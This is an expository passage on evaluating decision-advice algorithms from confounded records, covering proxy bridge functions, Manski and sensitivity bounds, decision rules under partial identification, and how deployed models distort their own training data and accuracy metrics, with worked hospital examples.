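A proxy is recorded information that partly reflects an unrecorded fact. Using one imperfect proxy leaves most of the bias in place, as the table of labels showed, but using two proxies with independent errors can remove it.

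Suppose a nurse rates every patient's severity on arrival, and a blood test also indicates severity but comes back after the doctor has chosen the treatment. Each is right 80% of the time. Among the 500 patients on A, the nurse rated 340 as severe. The blood test marked 260 of these as severe and 80 as mild, and 211 survived. Of the 160 whom the nurse rated as mild, the test marked 80 as severe and 80 as mild, and 124 survived. The analyst looks for two scores, s for a "severe" test result and m for a "mild" one, that add up to the number of survivors in both groups:

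260 s + 80 m = 211

80 s + 80 m = 124

The solution is s = 0.483 and m = 1.067. These values exaggerate the difference between the two test results to make up for the test's errors, so they are not survival rates and one of them can exceed 1. The test marks half of all 1,000 patients as severe, so the estimated survival on A is (0.483 + 1.067)/2 = 0.775. The same steps for B give 0.70.

Both answers are right because the nurse's rating is related to the test result and survival only through severity. Scores that match survival in both of the nurse's groups must therefore also match it among truly mild and truly severe cases. Liao and colleagues call these scores a bridge function. They extend the method to more complicated data and combine it with instruments and with records from several populations. They support it with proofs and numerical experiments, so how often real hospital records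 contain suitable proxies remains uncertain.

The method fails if the doctor saw the test result before choosing, or if the nurse's rating affected survival in some other way, for example by getting the patient a bed sooner. It also fails if the proxies share their errors. In the extreme case, where a program copies both from the same note, the equations become 340 s = 211 and 160 m = 124, and the estimate for A returns to 0.698. Weak proxies make the estimate unstable. If the nurse's rating were little better than a guess, the nurse's two groups would have almost the same survival rate and mix of test results. The two equations would then contain nearly the same information, and a few chance deaths could change the answer completely.

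## Bounds on the value of advice

Even when an unrecorded fact may have influenced old decisions, the records still rule out some policy values. Partial identification means finding the range that remains. Take the version of the hospital example in which nobody recorded severity. Of the 500 patients on A, 335 survived, and that is true whatever U was. The record doesn't show how the other 500 would have fared on A. At worst they would all have died and at best they would all have lived, so survival under "A for everyone" lies between

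335/1000 = 0.335 and (335 + 500)/1000 = 0.835

By the same reasoning, the value of "B for everyone" lies between 0.41 and 0.91. Both ranges contain the true values, 0.775 and 0.70, but also the misleading estimates, 0.67 and 0.82.

The economist Charles Manski published worst-case bounds of this kind in 1990. They need consistency and a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, but not ignorability. For a policy π that assigns one option to each record, split the cases as before by whether the decision D matched the advice:

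V(π) = E[ Y · 1{D = π(X)} ] + E[ Y(π(X)) · 1{D ≠ π(X)} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The data supply the first term. If every outcome lies between y_min and y_max, the second term lies between P(D ≠ π(X)) · y_min and P(D ≠ π(X)) · y_max, so

width of the range = P(D ≠ π(X)) × (y_max − y_min)

When the outcome is survival, the width of the bounds equals the share of cases in which the advice and the decision differed. That share is 0.5 for both policies here, and data from a million more patients would not reduce it.

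### Why records alone never prove an improvement

The value of existing practice is E[Y], which the record shows directly. Subtracting it from the value of the new policy removes all the cases where the two agree:

V(π) − E[Y] = E[ (Y(π(X)) − Y) · 1{D ≠ π(X)} ]

In every remaining case, Y is recorded and Y(π(X)) is missing. Every missing outcome could equal y_min, and no recorded outcome is lower than that, so the difference could be zero or negative. The lower bound on the improvement is therefore never above zero, however good the advisor is. Likewise, every missing outcome could equal y_max, so the data can never show that the advisor is worse than existing practice. For "A for everyone", the change could be anything from 410 fewer survivors per 1,000 to 90 more.

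The same argument applies to comparing two proposed policies. Where they recommend different options, the records show the result of at most one option, so they can never rule out that the policies perform equally well. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls Manski's bounds too conservative to identify whether one action is superior to another. Any claim from old records that an advisor would outperform doctors depends on an assumption, stated or not, about the missing outcomes.

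### Limiting the influence of the unrecorded fact

The worst case for A is hard to believe. All 500 patients on B would have to be people whom A would have killed, so the doctors would have needed near-perfect foresight. A sensitivity model excludes such extremes by limiting how strongly U can have influenced the choice of treatment. In the marginal sensitivity model, as Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the limit is a number Γ of at least 1:

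1/Γ ≤ (odds of option d given x and u) / (odds of option d given x) ≤ Γ

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If Γ is 1, U had no influence and ignorability holds. In the hospital, half of all patients received A, so the odds given the record are 1. Severe patients had an 80% probability of receiving A, which gives odds of 4, and mild patients had odds of 1/4. The true Γ is therefore 4, though an analyst without severity data couldn't know that.

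The limit on the odds becomes a limit on the weights. If the analyst knew U, each patient on A would get the weight 1/P(A | x, u). Writing e for P(A | x), the model implies

1 + (1 − e)/(Γe) ≤ 1/P(A | x, u) ≤ 1 + Γ(1 − e)/e

With e = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the weights lie between 1.25 and 5. They must also add up to 1,000, because the 500 patients on A have to represent the whole hospital.

The lower bound uses the permitted weights that give the fewest survivors. Each of the 335 survivors on A gets the minimum weight of 1.25, for a total of about 419. The 165 patients who died share the remaining 581, about 3.5 each, which is below the cap of 5. Survival on A is therefore at least 0.42. For the upper bound, the patients who died get 1.25 each, about 206 in total, and the survivors get the other 794, so survival on A is at most 0.79. If the weights did not have to add up to 1,000, every survivor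 could have weight 5, and the upper bound would be 1,675 survivors out of 1,000.

| Γ | Permitted weights | Survival on A | Survival on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.78 to 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.51 to 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.55 to 0.89 |
| No limit | 1 or more | 0.335 to 0.835 | 0.41 to 0.91 |

At the true Γ of 4 the ranges overlap widely, so neither treatment wins. At 1.5 they don't overlap at all, and an analyst would report that B is better even after allowing for unmeasured confounding. That ranking is wrong, and neither range contains the true value. (All the ranges treat the recorded proportions as exact. With only 1,000 patients, sampling error would widen them further.)

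### How anyone could know Γ

The analyst can't estimate Γ from the records, which show only that half of the patients received A. Namkoong and colleagues say that the analyst should choose it using expert knowledge, for example by consulting the doctors who made the decisions. The choice is easier when Γ is expressed in probabilities. In this hospital, Γ = 1.5 means that no unrecorded fact could have moved a patient's chance of getting A below 40% or above 60%. If asked how often very ill patients got A, a doctor there would immediately reject those limits.

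*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* is more sceptical, arguing that it is hard to reason about limits on how unrecorded facts influenced people's past choices. Several people may also have shaped one decision, as when a bank offers a loan and the applicant turns it down.

Γ also limits the most extreme case, not the typical one. If three patients in the 1,000 had an unrecorded allergy to B and therefore always got A, their odds of getting A would be infinite, and no finite Γ would be correct. Namkoong and colleagues define Γ differently, using an older definition by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum that compares two patients with the same record but different values of U. In the hospital, the odds of getting A are 4 for a severe patient and 1/4 for a mild one, so Γ is 16 under Rosenbaum's definition and 4 under the marginal model.

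Many analysts report the Γ at which their conclusion fails instead of choosing a value. Here the two ranges first touch at about 1.83, so B is the better treatment provided that no unrecorded fact moved anyone's chance of getting A outside 35% to 65%. Readers still have to judge whether that assumption is plausible, and someone who has never seen the hospital might think 1.83 is a generous allowance.

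### Limiting the difference in outcomes

*Robust Design and Evaluation* places the limit on outcomes instead. Let δ be the average outcome under an option among people who didn't get it, minus the average among people who did. For treatment A in the hospital,

E[Y(A)] = 0.67 + 0.5 × δ

since half the patients didn't get A. Ignorability means that δ is zero, and Manski's bounds allow anything from −0.67 to +0.33. The true δ is 0.21, because the patients on B were mostly mild cases and 88% of them would have survived on A.

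A doctor who can't estimate the size of δ may still know its sign. If A usually went to the sicker patients, those on B would have done at least as well on A as the patients who received it, so δ is at least zero for A and, by the same reasoning, at most zero for B. The range for A is then 0.67 to 0.835, and the range for B is 0.41 to 0.82. The two misleading estimates are now the lower limit for A and the upper limit for B.

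Instruments also limit δ. In the earlier example, the hospital randomly assigned patients to two doctors, the first of whom gave A to 60% of patients and the second to 40%. Because their patients are alike, Manski's argument works on either group alone. Among the first doctor's patients, 41.25% received A and survived, and 40% didn't receive it, so survival on A lies between 0.41 and 0.81. The second doctor's patients give the tighter range for B, 0.48 to 0.88. These ranges are wide, but unlike the earlier estimate of 0.075, they don't require monotonicity and apply to the whole population.

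The researchers tried their method on 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that people without a loan would have defaulted at least as often as borrowers with the same record, and at most Γ times as often. (This Γ multiplies a default rate, not the odds of a decision.) The highest possible default rate for applicants with a given record is then

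rate among borrowers × [1 + (Γ − 1) × share without a loan]

Suppose 2% of borrowers default in each of two groups of applicants, but 90% of one group and 10% of the other got loans. With Γ = 2, the upper limits on the groups' default rates are 2.2% and 3.8%. A score based on the upper limit therefore ranks people differently from one trained on borrowers alone. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching between the two scores would change its decision on 10.1% of all applications.

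The researchers also checked whether a standard score was less accurate for poorer applicants. Under ignorability, its error was 24.2% larger for applicants below the median income than for those above it. This gap could disappear only if people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. However, the score separated defaulters from other borrowers about equally well in both income groups, so the existence of a gap depended on the measure of accuracy.

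### Comparing two policies directly

Comparing two policies by finding a range for each one's performance and subtracting usually overstates the uncertainty, because both ranges include doubt about cases that the policies treat the same way. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* removes this shared doubt by finding the range of the difference directly.

Suppose doctors choose which of 1,000 patients to test for a disease, and an algorithm would choose differently. A correct decision is to test a patient who is ill or not to test one who is healthy. Test results exist only for the patients the doctors chose to test.

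| Tested by | Patients | Ill | Algorithm's correct decisions minus doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | on record | 0 |
| Doctors only | 100 | 30 | +40 |
| Algorithm only | 100 | unknown | −100 to +100 |
| Neither | 600 | unknown | 0 |

The algorithm and the doctors agree on not testing 600 patients, so the number of these patients who are ill doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. The algorithm therefore makes between 60 fewer and 140 more correct decisions than the doctors. Calculating a separate range of correct decisions for each and then subtracting would give a difference of −660 to +740. Which is more accurate depends only on how many of the 100 patients whom the algorithm alone would test are ill, and the algorithm is more accurate if more than 30 are.

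Such a comparison can sometimes favour the new policy without any assumption about U. If doctors had tested 500 patients whom the algorithm would skip, and only 50 were ill, the algorithm would make a net gain of 400 correct decisions there and could lose at most 100 elsewhere. This is consistent with the earlier proof, because a test result shows whether testing or skipping was the right decision, while a patient's survival on A doesn't show whether they would have survived on B.

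The researchers applied their method to about 48,000 synthetic patient records imitating data from a programme for people with high medical needs. Physicians had enrolled patients with the help of a risk score, whereas the proposed policy would enrol them by predicted cost alone. Using the marginal sensitivity model, the researchers compared how often each policy was right to leave someone out. With the direct range, the proposed policy was worse in every group except white patients under 65. With separate ranges, the analysis was conclusive only for patients aged 65 and over. The proposed policy also had the higher expected loss if missing a sick patient counted ten times as much as enrolling a healthy one. The researchers don't regard this as a verdict on the real programme because the records were synthetic. The result also holds only up to the Γ they allowed.

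### Several decisions in a row

Confounding compounds over a course of treatment, much as importance weights do. Suppose a treatment has no effect, half the patients will survive regardless, and doctors have a vague sense of which half. At each step they treat future survivors with probability 60% and the others with probability 40%, so Γ is only 1.5 in the marginal model. After ten steps, among patients treated every time, survivors outnumber those who die by 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1. Off-policy evaluation then estimates 98% survival for "always treat" and 2% for "never treat", however many patients are on record. Namkoong and colleagues use a similar example to show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

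Ranges that allow for unrecorded confounding at every step are too wide to be useful. To narrow them, Namkoong and colleagues assume that the unrecorded factor affected only one decision, at a known time. In their sepsis example, the doctor who first decides on antibiotics may know about another illness that isn't on record, while the intensive-care team later follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

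Their method bounds the average outcome among patients who got the other option at that step. For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, those patients' odds of survival are at worst the observed odds divided by Γ. For other outcomes, the researchers fit a prediction model, penalising overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. A cruder method multiplies the weight of every good outcome by 1/Γ and of every bad one by Γ, without requiring that the weights still represent the whole population.

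Both methods were tested in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics at the start with probability 69% or 31%, depending on a hidden variable that also affected recovery. This corresponds to a Γ of 5 in Rosenbaum's sense. The new method showed that starting antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, a range that includes the true value. The cruder method showed this only up to 1.75.

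They also used a simulator of language therapy for autistic children who speak very little. One policy started with therapy and added a speech-generating device for slow responders, while the other used the device throughout. In a version where the first policy was worse, ordinary off-policy evaluation rated it higher, but the bounds showed that confounding could account for its whole apparent advantage. In a version where it was better, the bounds confirmed this up to a Γ of 4.2. These tests favour the method, because the researchers added the confounding to existing simulators and let U affect only one decision. The method also uses importance weights, and the researchers found that lack of overlap became a problem beyond ten steps.

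Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step of a process that continues indefinitely, but they instead require that earlier treatment did not influence U. U can be a lasting trait, such as a patient's social circumstances, or a condition drawn at random at each step. The analyst can then replace the product of weights with one weight per state, which is the share of time the new policy would spend in that state divided by the share the old policy spent there. These weights must be consistent with one another, because the time spent in a state depends on how often the process arrives from other states. The bounds are the lowest and highest average rewards given by any set of weights that is consistent in this way and stays within the limit set by Γ.

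The paper's simplest test uses a process that moves between two states with rewards of 1 and 2, and the true average is 1.5. The old policy chose an action with probability 1/4 or 3/4 depending on a hidden condition, which makes Γ equal to 3. With Γ set to 3, the range contained 1.5 in every version tested. Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of states grows, so the paper also develops an approximate search. If the search misses the true extremes, the reported range will be too narrow. The restriction on U is a serious limitation for sepsis, because how ill a patient looks depends on earlier treatment.

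### Choosing when the ranges overlap

A doctor has to choose a treatment even when the bounds don't determine which is better. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, compares several rules from decision theory for making this choice. Maximin chooses the option with the highest lower bound, and maximax the one with the highest upper bound. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. With two options, this is the one whose range has the higher midpoint.

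Cui illustrates the rules with survey data on whether education beyond high school raises earnings, using a nearby four-year college as the instrument. For one example student, maximax recommends more education, while maximin and minimax regret recommend against it. Cui concludes that no rule is best by every standard.

In the hospital, at the true Γ of 4, all three rules choose B, the worse treatment. The bounds show that the ranking is uncertain, but they don't correct it. If we also know that A went to the sicker patients, the ranges become 0.67 to 0.835 for A and 0.41 to 0.82 for B, even with no limit on Γ. Maximin then chooses A. So does minimax regret, since the largest possible regret is 0.15 for A and 0.425 for B.

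An advisor trained on a lower bound follows maximin, choosing the option with the highest lower bound. Suppose one option is to leave the decision to the doctors, whose patients survive at a rate of 0.745. At Γ = 4, the lower bounds on survival are 0.42 for "A for everyone" and 0.55 for "B for everyone", so the advisor recommends leaving the decision to the doctors. This avoids the 45 extra deaths per 1,000 that "B for everyone" would cause, but fails to save the 30 patients that "A for everyone" would save. At Γ = 1.5, the lower bound for B is 0.775, so the advisor recommends "B for everyone". Training on a worst case therefore protects patients only if Γ is large enough.

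With a large Γ, the pessimistic reward favours existing practice because the record gives the value of practice directly, while any departure from it is scored at the lowest value in its possible range. With no limit on Γ, no departure can score higher than existing practice, as the proof above showed. Unlike a penalty that guards only against sampling error, this one doesn't shrink as records accumulate, so an advisor could learn from ten million cases and still recommend what doctors already do, even where something else works better.

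Minimax regret also counts the possible loss from keeping the current treatment. Suppose that treatment saves 60% of severe patients and a new drug would save between 50% and 95%. Maximin favours the current treatment, but minimax regret favours the drug, because keeping the current treatment could lose up to 35 lives per 100 patients and switching could lose at most 10. Cui also considers randomised rules. Giving the drug to a random 78% of patients would reduce the largest possible expected loss to about 8 lives per 100.

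But minimax regret can favor an unknown treatment over a known one. If the current treatment saves 45% of patients, the rule will replace it with a drug about which nothing is known, because the drug's survival rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the midpoint of that range is 0.5. Cui's list includes a stricter rule for healthcare, which departs from a default treatment only when the lower bound on the benefit is above zero. That rule would never select the unknown drug, and without assumptions about U it would never depart from any default.

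## When the advice changes the data

The methods described so far assume that the records come from doctors who decided without an advisor. Once a hospital starts using one, doctors have received a recommendation for each patient in the new records. That advice influences which patients get which treatment, and sometimes how they fare on it. It therefore affects records that would otherwise be well suited to further training, because they are recent and show what followed the advisor's recommendations.

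### Doctors choose when to follow

Suppose an advisor recommends A for 1,000 patients. Doctors give A to 800 of them. They give B to the other 200 because they see a danger that isn't in those patients' records.

| Doctor's response | Patients | Survival | Survival if everyone got A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice (A) | 800 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Overrode it (B) | 200 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

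The hospital observes the third column but not the last one. A manager who compares 0.85 with 0.60 might well tell doctors to stop overriding the advisor. If doctors always followed it, survival would fall from 0.80 to 0.76, which is 40 more deaths. Training on an outcome reward has the same flaw if it scores recommendations only where doctors followed them, because it then treats 0.85 as A's survival rate for all such patients.

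McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) model this situation formally in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*. The algorithm turns X into a recommendation R, and the human chooses D after seeing R and some private information that depends on U. U also affects the potential outcomes, so logging all of the algorithm's inputs doesn't remove the confounding.

The figure of 0.80 averages over all 1,000 patients, whatever their doctors did, so it still estimates the value of giving this advice to these doctors. But it doesn't show whether the overrides were wise. If the 200 patients whose doctors overrode the advice would have survived at a rate of 0.70 on A, following the advice every time would have raised overall survival to 0.82. The records can't confirm this, because they would be the same whatever those patients' survival rate on A would have been. Without further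 assumptions, overall survival if every doctor had followed the advice could be anything from 0.68 to 0.88.

Experience elsewhere also doesn't settle which case is typical. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites research in which giving store managers discretion could raise profits, because they had information the system lacked, and a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which letting merchants override demand forecasts did harm on average.

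Doctors may also follow advice that they think is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) treats a recommendation as a default that doctors are reluctant to overrule, perhaps because a doctor who departs from it expects more blame if the patient dies. The advice then changes the doctor's preferences as well as beliefs, and the results can be worse than with no advice. Replacing the recommendation with a risk score doesn't necessarily help, because people infer a recommendation from the score. The paper shows that withholding advice in some cases can improve decisions, even though the doctor loses information.

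A new version of the advisor will change how often doctors follow it, so its results are hard to predict from those of the old version. Suppose a better version recognises 50 of the 200 dangerous cases and correctly recommends B for them. Doctors now trust it more, and override its advice in only 50 of the remaining 150. Of the 200 patients, 100 get B and 100 get A, so overall survival falls from 0.80 under the old version to 0.78. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) tries to evaluate an untested model using an earlier model's randomised trial. To do so, it explicitly assumes that, when the correctness of a prediction is held fixed, outcomes change in a consistent direction as the model's overall performance rises. Its reasoning is that people act more readily on the predictions of better models.

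### Harm that makes a model look accurate

Hospitals often monitor a deployed model by checking whether its predictions still come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can pass this check because its use harmed patients.

Their example is a medical centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer, since the side effects are unpleasant. The centre decides to reserve treatment for patients likely to live longest, and trains a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy. With invented survival rates, and assuming that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, the results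 might be:

| Tumour | Patients | Model's prediction | Survival before (all treated) | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 (untreated) |

The new policy costs 100 lives. The usual measure of how well a model separates two groups is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If p is the share of slow-growing tumours, a and b are the survival rates for slow and fast ones, and s is overall survival, then

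AUC = ½ + p(1 − p)(a − b) / (2s(1 − s))

This gives 0.60 before the model came into use and 0.71 after. Withdrawing a helpful treatment from the group with the worse outlook lowers b and widens the gap between the groups. Overall survival s changes too, but van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this change never cancels the effect.

Their theorem concerns a treatment, an outcome and a patient feature that each take two values. It assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. A model is harmful if some group does worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises. Under these assumptions, a non-trivial set of models is both harmful and self-fulfilling. If the hospital treats patients with the best outlook and the treatment never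 harms anyone, every model the theorem covers is self-fulfilling, even those that were inaccurate on the old records. Whether a model does harm depends only on who gains or loses treatment and how the treatment affects them, so high accuracy before deployment doesn't rule out harm either.

The change in AUC can still be informative to someone who knows the old policy:

| Model used to treat | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
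|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |

The researchers also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect. Some models caused harm while their AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average and its effect varied little between groups. Before adopting a model, hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one, and the paper leaves such mixed policies, and features with many values, to future work. This limits the table's use as a practical test. AUC is still not a safeguard, because one realistic counterexample shows that a model can score well and do harm.

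Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates, would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, because patients with a predicted survival of 0.40 now survive at a rate of 0.20. But a model that improves treatment also loses calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has changed no group's outcomes. Each group either got the same treatment as before or was unaffected by the change. Retraining would restore calibration in the radiotherapy example by lowering the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours to 0.20, which would make the case for leaving those patients untreated look stronger.

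A perfectly calibrated forecast can also mislead a doctor who doesn't know how past patients were treated, as *2-Step Agent* (2026) shows with a small model. A patient's condition alone would give an outcome of 1, but the forecast is 2 because past patients received one unit of treatment on average, and each unit improved the outcome by 1. The doctor wrongly believes that the past average was one unit below zero on the treatment scale, and so infers that each unit of treatment lowers the outcome by 1. Without the forecast, the doctor would have chosen the better option, but now chooses the worse one, which lowers the expected outcome by 1. Telling the doctor the true historical average fixes the error.

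Doctors make self-fulfilling forecasts without any model. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery, and after talking with his family they withdraw life support. If the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 comatose survivors, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Outside experts thought that 913 of these patients had had some chance of recovery. Their judgement can't prove the forecasts wrong, because nobody observed what would have happened with continued life support. But an advisor trained on these deaths would learn that the doctors' pessimistic forecasts were correct. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues,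 2026) avoids this problem by studying patients whose life support continued, so a poor prognosis could turn out wrong.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also turn out wrong because it led people to prevent the event. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts mortality forecasts, which can lead doctors to stop treatment, with hospital readmission forecasts, which can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

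Suppose a model flags 100 patients out of 1,000. Without follow-up calls, 40 of the flagged patients would be readmitted, and so would 10% of the rest. Nurses call the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 40 readmissions. The records show a readmission rate of 10% in both groups, and the model's AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing. Without the calls, it would have been 0.62. A hospital that scored the model on accuracy would count 90 of the 100 warnings as false alarms and might switch it off.

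According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), an effective warning system for school dropout should behave this way. This behavior also makes poor results harder to interpret when they come from hospitals already using a model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is used in hundreds of American hospitals, found that the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention this evaluation as one where a low score might partly reflect the model's benefit. It might equally reflect a bad model, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

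Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, come to a similar conclusion about estimates made before deployment. Without data on what the intervention does, such evaluations need strong assumptions, provide only a best-case bound on the outcomes prevented, or don't estimate anything meaningful. (A forecaster paid for accuracy also has a motive to steer decisions towards outcomes that are easy to predict.)

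### Retraining on advised cases

The more closely doctors follow an advisor, the fewer cases of the alternatives its records contain. Suppose an early version wrongly recommends B for mild patients, whose survival rate is 0.90 on B and 0.95 on A, and doctors follow 99% of its recommendations. Of the next 500 mild patients, only five get A. Even if all five survive, the 95% lower limit for A is 0.55, compared with about 0.88 for B. A new version trained on these cautious lower limits will therefore recommend B again. The five patients on A are also unusual, because their doctors had some reason to override the advice.

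Risk scores have a related problem. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, consider a hospital that repeatedly replaces its score with one trained on the latest patients. Let Y = 1 now stand for a bad event. The first score, ρ₀, estimates E[Y | X], the risk when doctors have no score. The second, ρ₁, estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

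where do(ρ₀) means that the hospital calculated the first score and showed it to doctors. Once every doctor sees the score, the risk without it becomes a counterfactual that nobody observes.

Each new score depends on the previous one, ρ_{e+1} = h(ρ_e), where h is a decreasing function because a higher score prompts more preventive care. Suppose a kind of patient has a risk of 0.60 without a score, and preventive care lowers the risk by half the score the doctor sees. The successive scores are 0.60, 0.30, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, settling at 0.40. That score accurately predicts the patient's risk after doctors have seen it and acted on it. But a doctor who takes it for the risk without preventive care will underestimate that risk, and may give the care to someone else.

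Liley and colleagues prove that if doctors react so strongly that the slope of h at its balance point is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they start exactly at the balance point. In a cruder version of their model, doctors act only on scores above 0.30, and acting cuts the risk from 0.60 to 0.10. The first score is 0.60, so doctors act and the next score is 0.10. They then stop acting, and 60% of these patients come to harm before the third score returns to 0.60. The paper compares this to influenza vaccination, which can make the disease look so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary. It also gives an example in which a better method of fitting the score leads to worse measured performance, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

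Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates a resident's risk of emergency admission within a year. General practitioners (GPs) have had access to version 3 since 2012–13. Version 4's training data covered about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already act on version 3. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* that if version 3 alerted GPs to a risk factor and they responded well, that factor would look less dangerous in the new training data. They suggest showing GPs the higher of the two versions' scores, which guards against underestimating risk but slightly reduces accuracy.

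The same feedback may affect the comparison between the versions. The 50,000 people ranked highest by version 4 included about 4,000 more who later had an emergency admission than the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3. But if a GP saw a high version 3 score and kept the patient out of hospital, that patient counts as an error for version 3, which may explain part of the difference.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians responded to a model and how well the response worked. They set each mortality model to detect 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classified. Retraining a model once lowered its specificity by 9% to 39%. Specificity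 fell by 8% to 15% for a mortality model built after the hospital had started using a different model, for kidney injury. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These results show that a hospital can spoil the training data for one advisor by introducing another, but they don't show whether patients did worse.

*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers can introduce confounding into software that recommends products, even though the program chooses what to show and the log contains everything it used. In the paper's example, the system uses two features of each user to choose recommendations. The engineers then decide that the second feature isn't worth the trouble, and train the next version on the same log without it. Because that feature influenced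 both the recommendation and the chance of a click, this is the runtime confounding that Coston and colleagues described, and the same remedy works.

In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate fell for one day after a feature was dropped, then recovered because the next day's log came from a system that used only the remaining feature. When the engineers instead ran the two versions side by side and trained both on a shared log, the simpler version's click rate stayed low for the whole test, because it kept learning from choices that depended on a feature it didn't have. Giving each version its own log removed the bias but left less data for each. The evidence is simulated, but dropping features and sharing logs are common practices. A hospital that dropped severity from its advisor's inputs would risk the same error if doctors had been following a version that used it.

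Advice can also determine which outcomes enter the log. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates the deployment of models that predict the results of three laboratory tests so that doctors can skip unnecessary ones. Skipped tests produce no results, and the resulting selective labels bias estimates of the models' accuracy. With language models, the advice may become part of the record. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that retraining a model on data that contain its own outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. Models that behave as if they sampled their answers tended to be more stable. For example, if 70% of notes favour A, a model that always writes the most likely answer will favour A every time, while one that samples will keep the share near 70%.

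Frequent retraining also lets one patient's outcome affect the next patient's treatment, by changing the model. Ordinary formulas for uncertainty assume that this doesn't happen. However, *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) points out that retraining can restore some overlap near the treatment threshold, because similar patients there get different treatments when an update moves the risk score or the threshold.

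### When advice acts without changing the treatment

Writing a patient's outcome as Y(d) assumes that advice affects the outcome only through the option taken. But a warning may lead nurses to check a patient more often even if the doctor prescribes the same drug, and a hopeful forecast may encourage the patient to finish the course. The outcome therefore has to be written as Y(r,d), where r is the recommendation and d is the option taken, and consistency becomes Y = Y(R,D). Records from before the advisor existed contain only Y(0,d), where 0 means no advice.

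Take the severe patients from the hospital example, who survive at a rate of 0.60 on A and 0.50 on B. An advisor recommends B and adds a warning about side effects, which prompts hourly checks that save 12 more patients in 100 on either drug. Survival on B with the warning is 0.62, which is better than the 0.60 that doctors achieved with A before. An outcome reward would treat the recommendation as an improvement. Let D(r) be the option that a doctor chooses after seeing r. The total effect of the advice then has two parts:

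Y(r, D(r)) − Y(0, D(0)) = [Y(r, D(r)) − Y(r, D(0))] + [Y(r, D(0)) − Y(0, D(0))]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the drug and the second is the direct effect of the advice. For these patients the average values are

0.62 − 0.60 = (0.62 − 0.72) + (0.72 − 0.60) = −0.10 + 0.12

The advisor recommended the worse drug but is credited with the effect of the nurses' checks on survival. With the same checks, the survival rate on drug A would have been 0.72.

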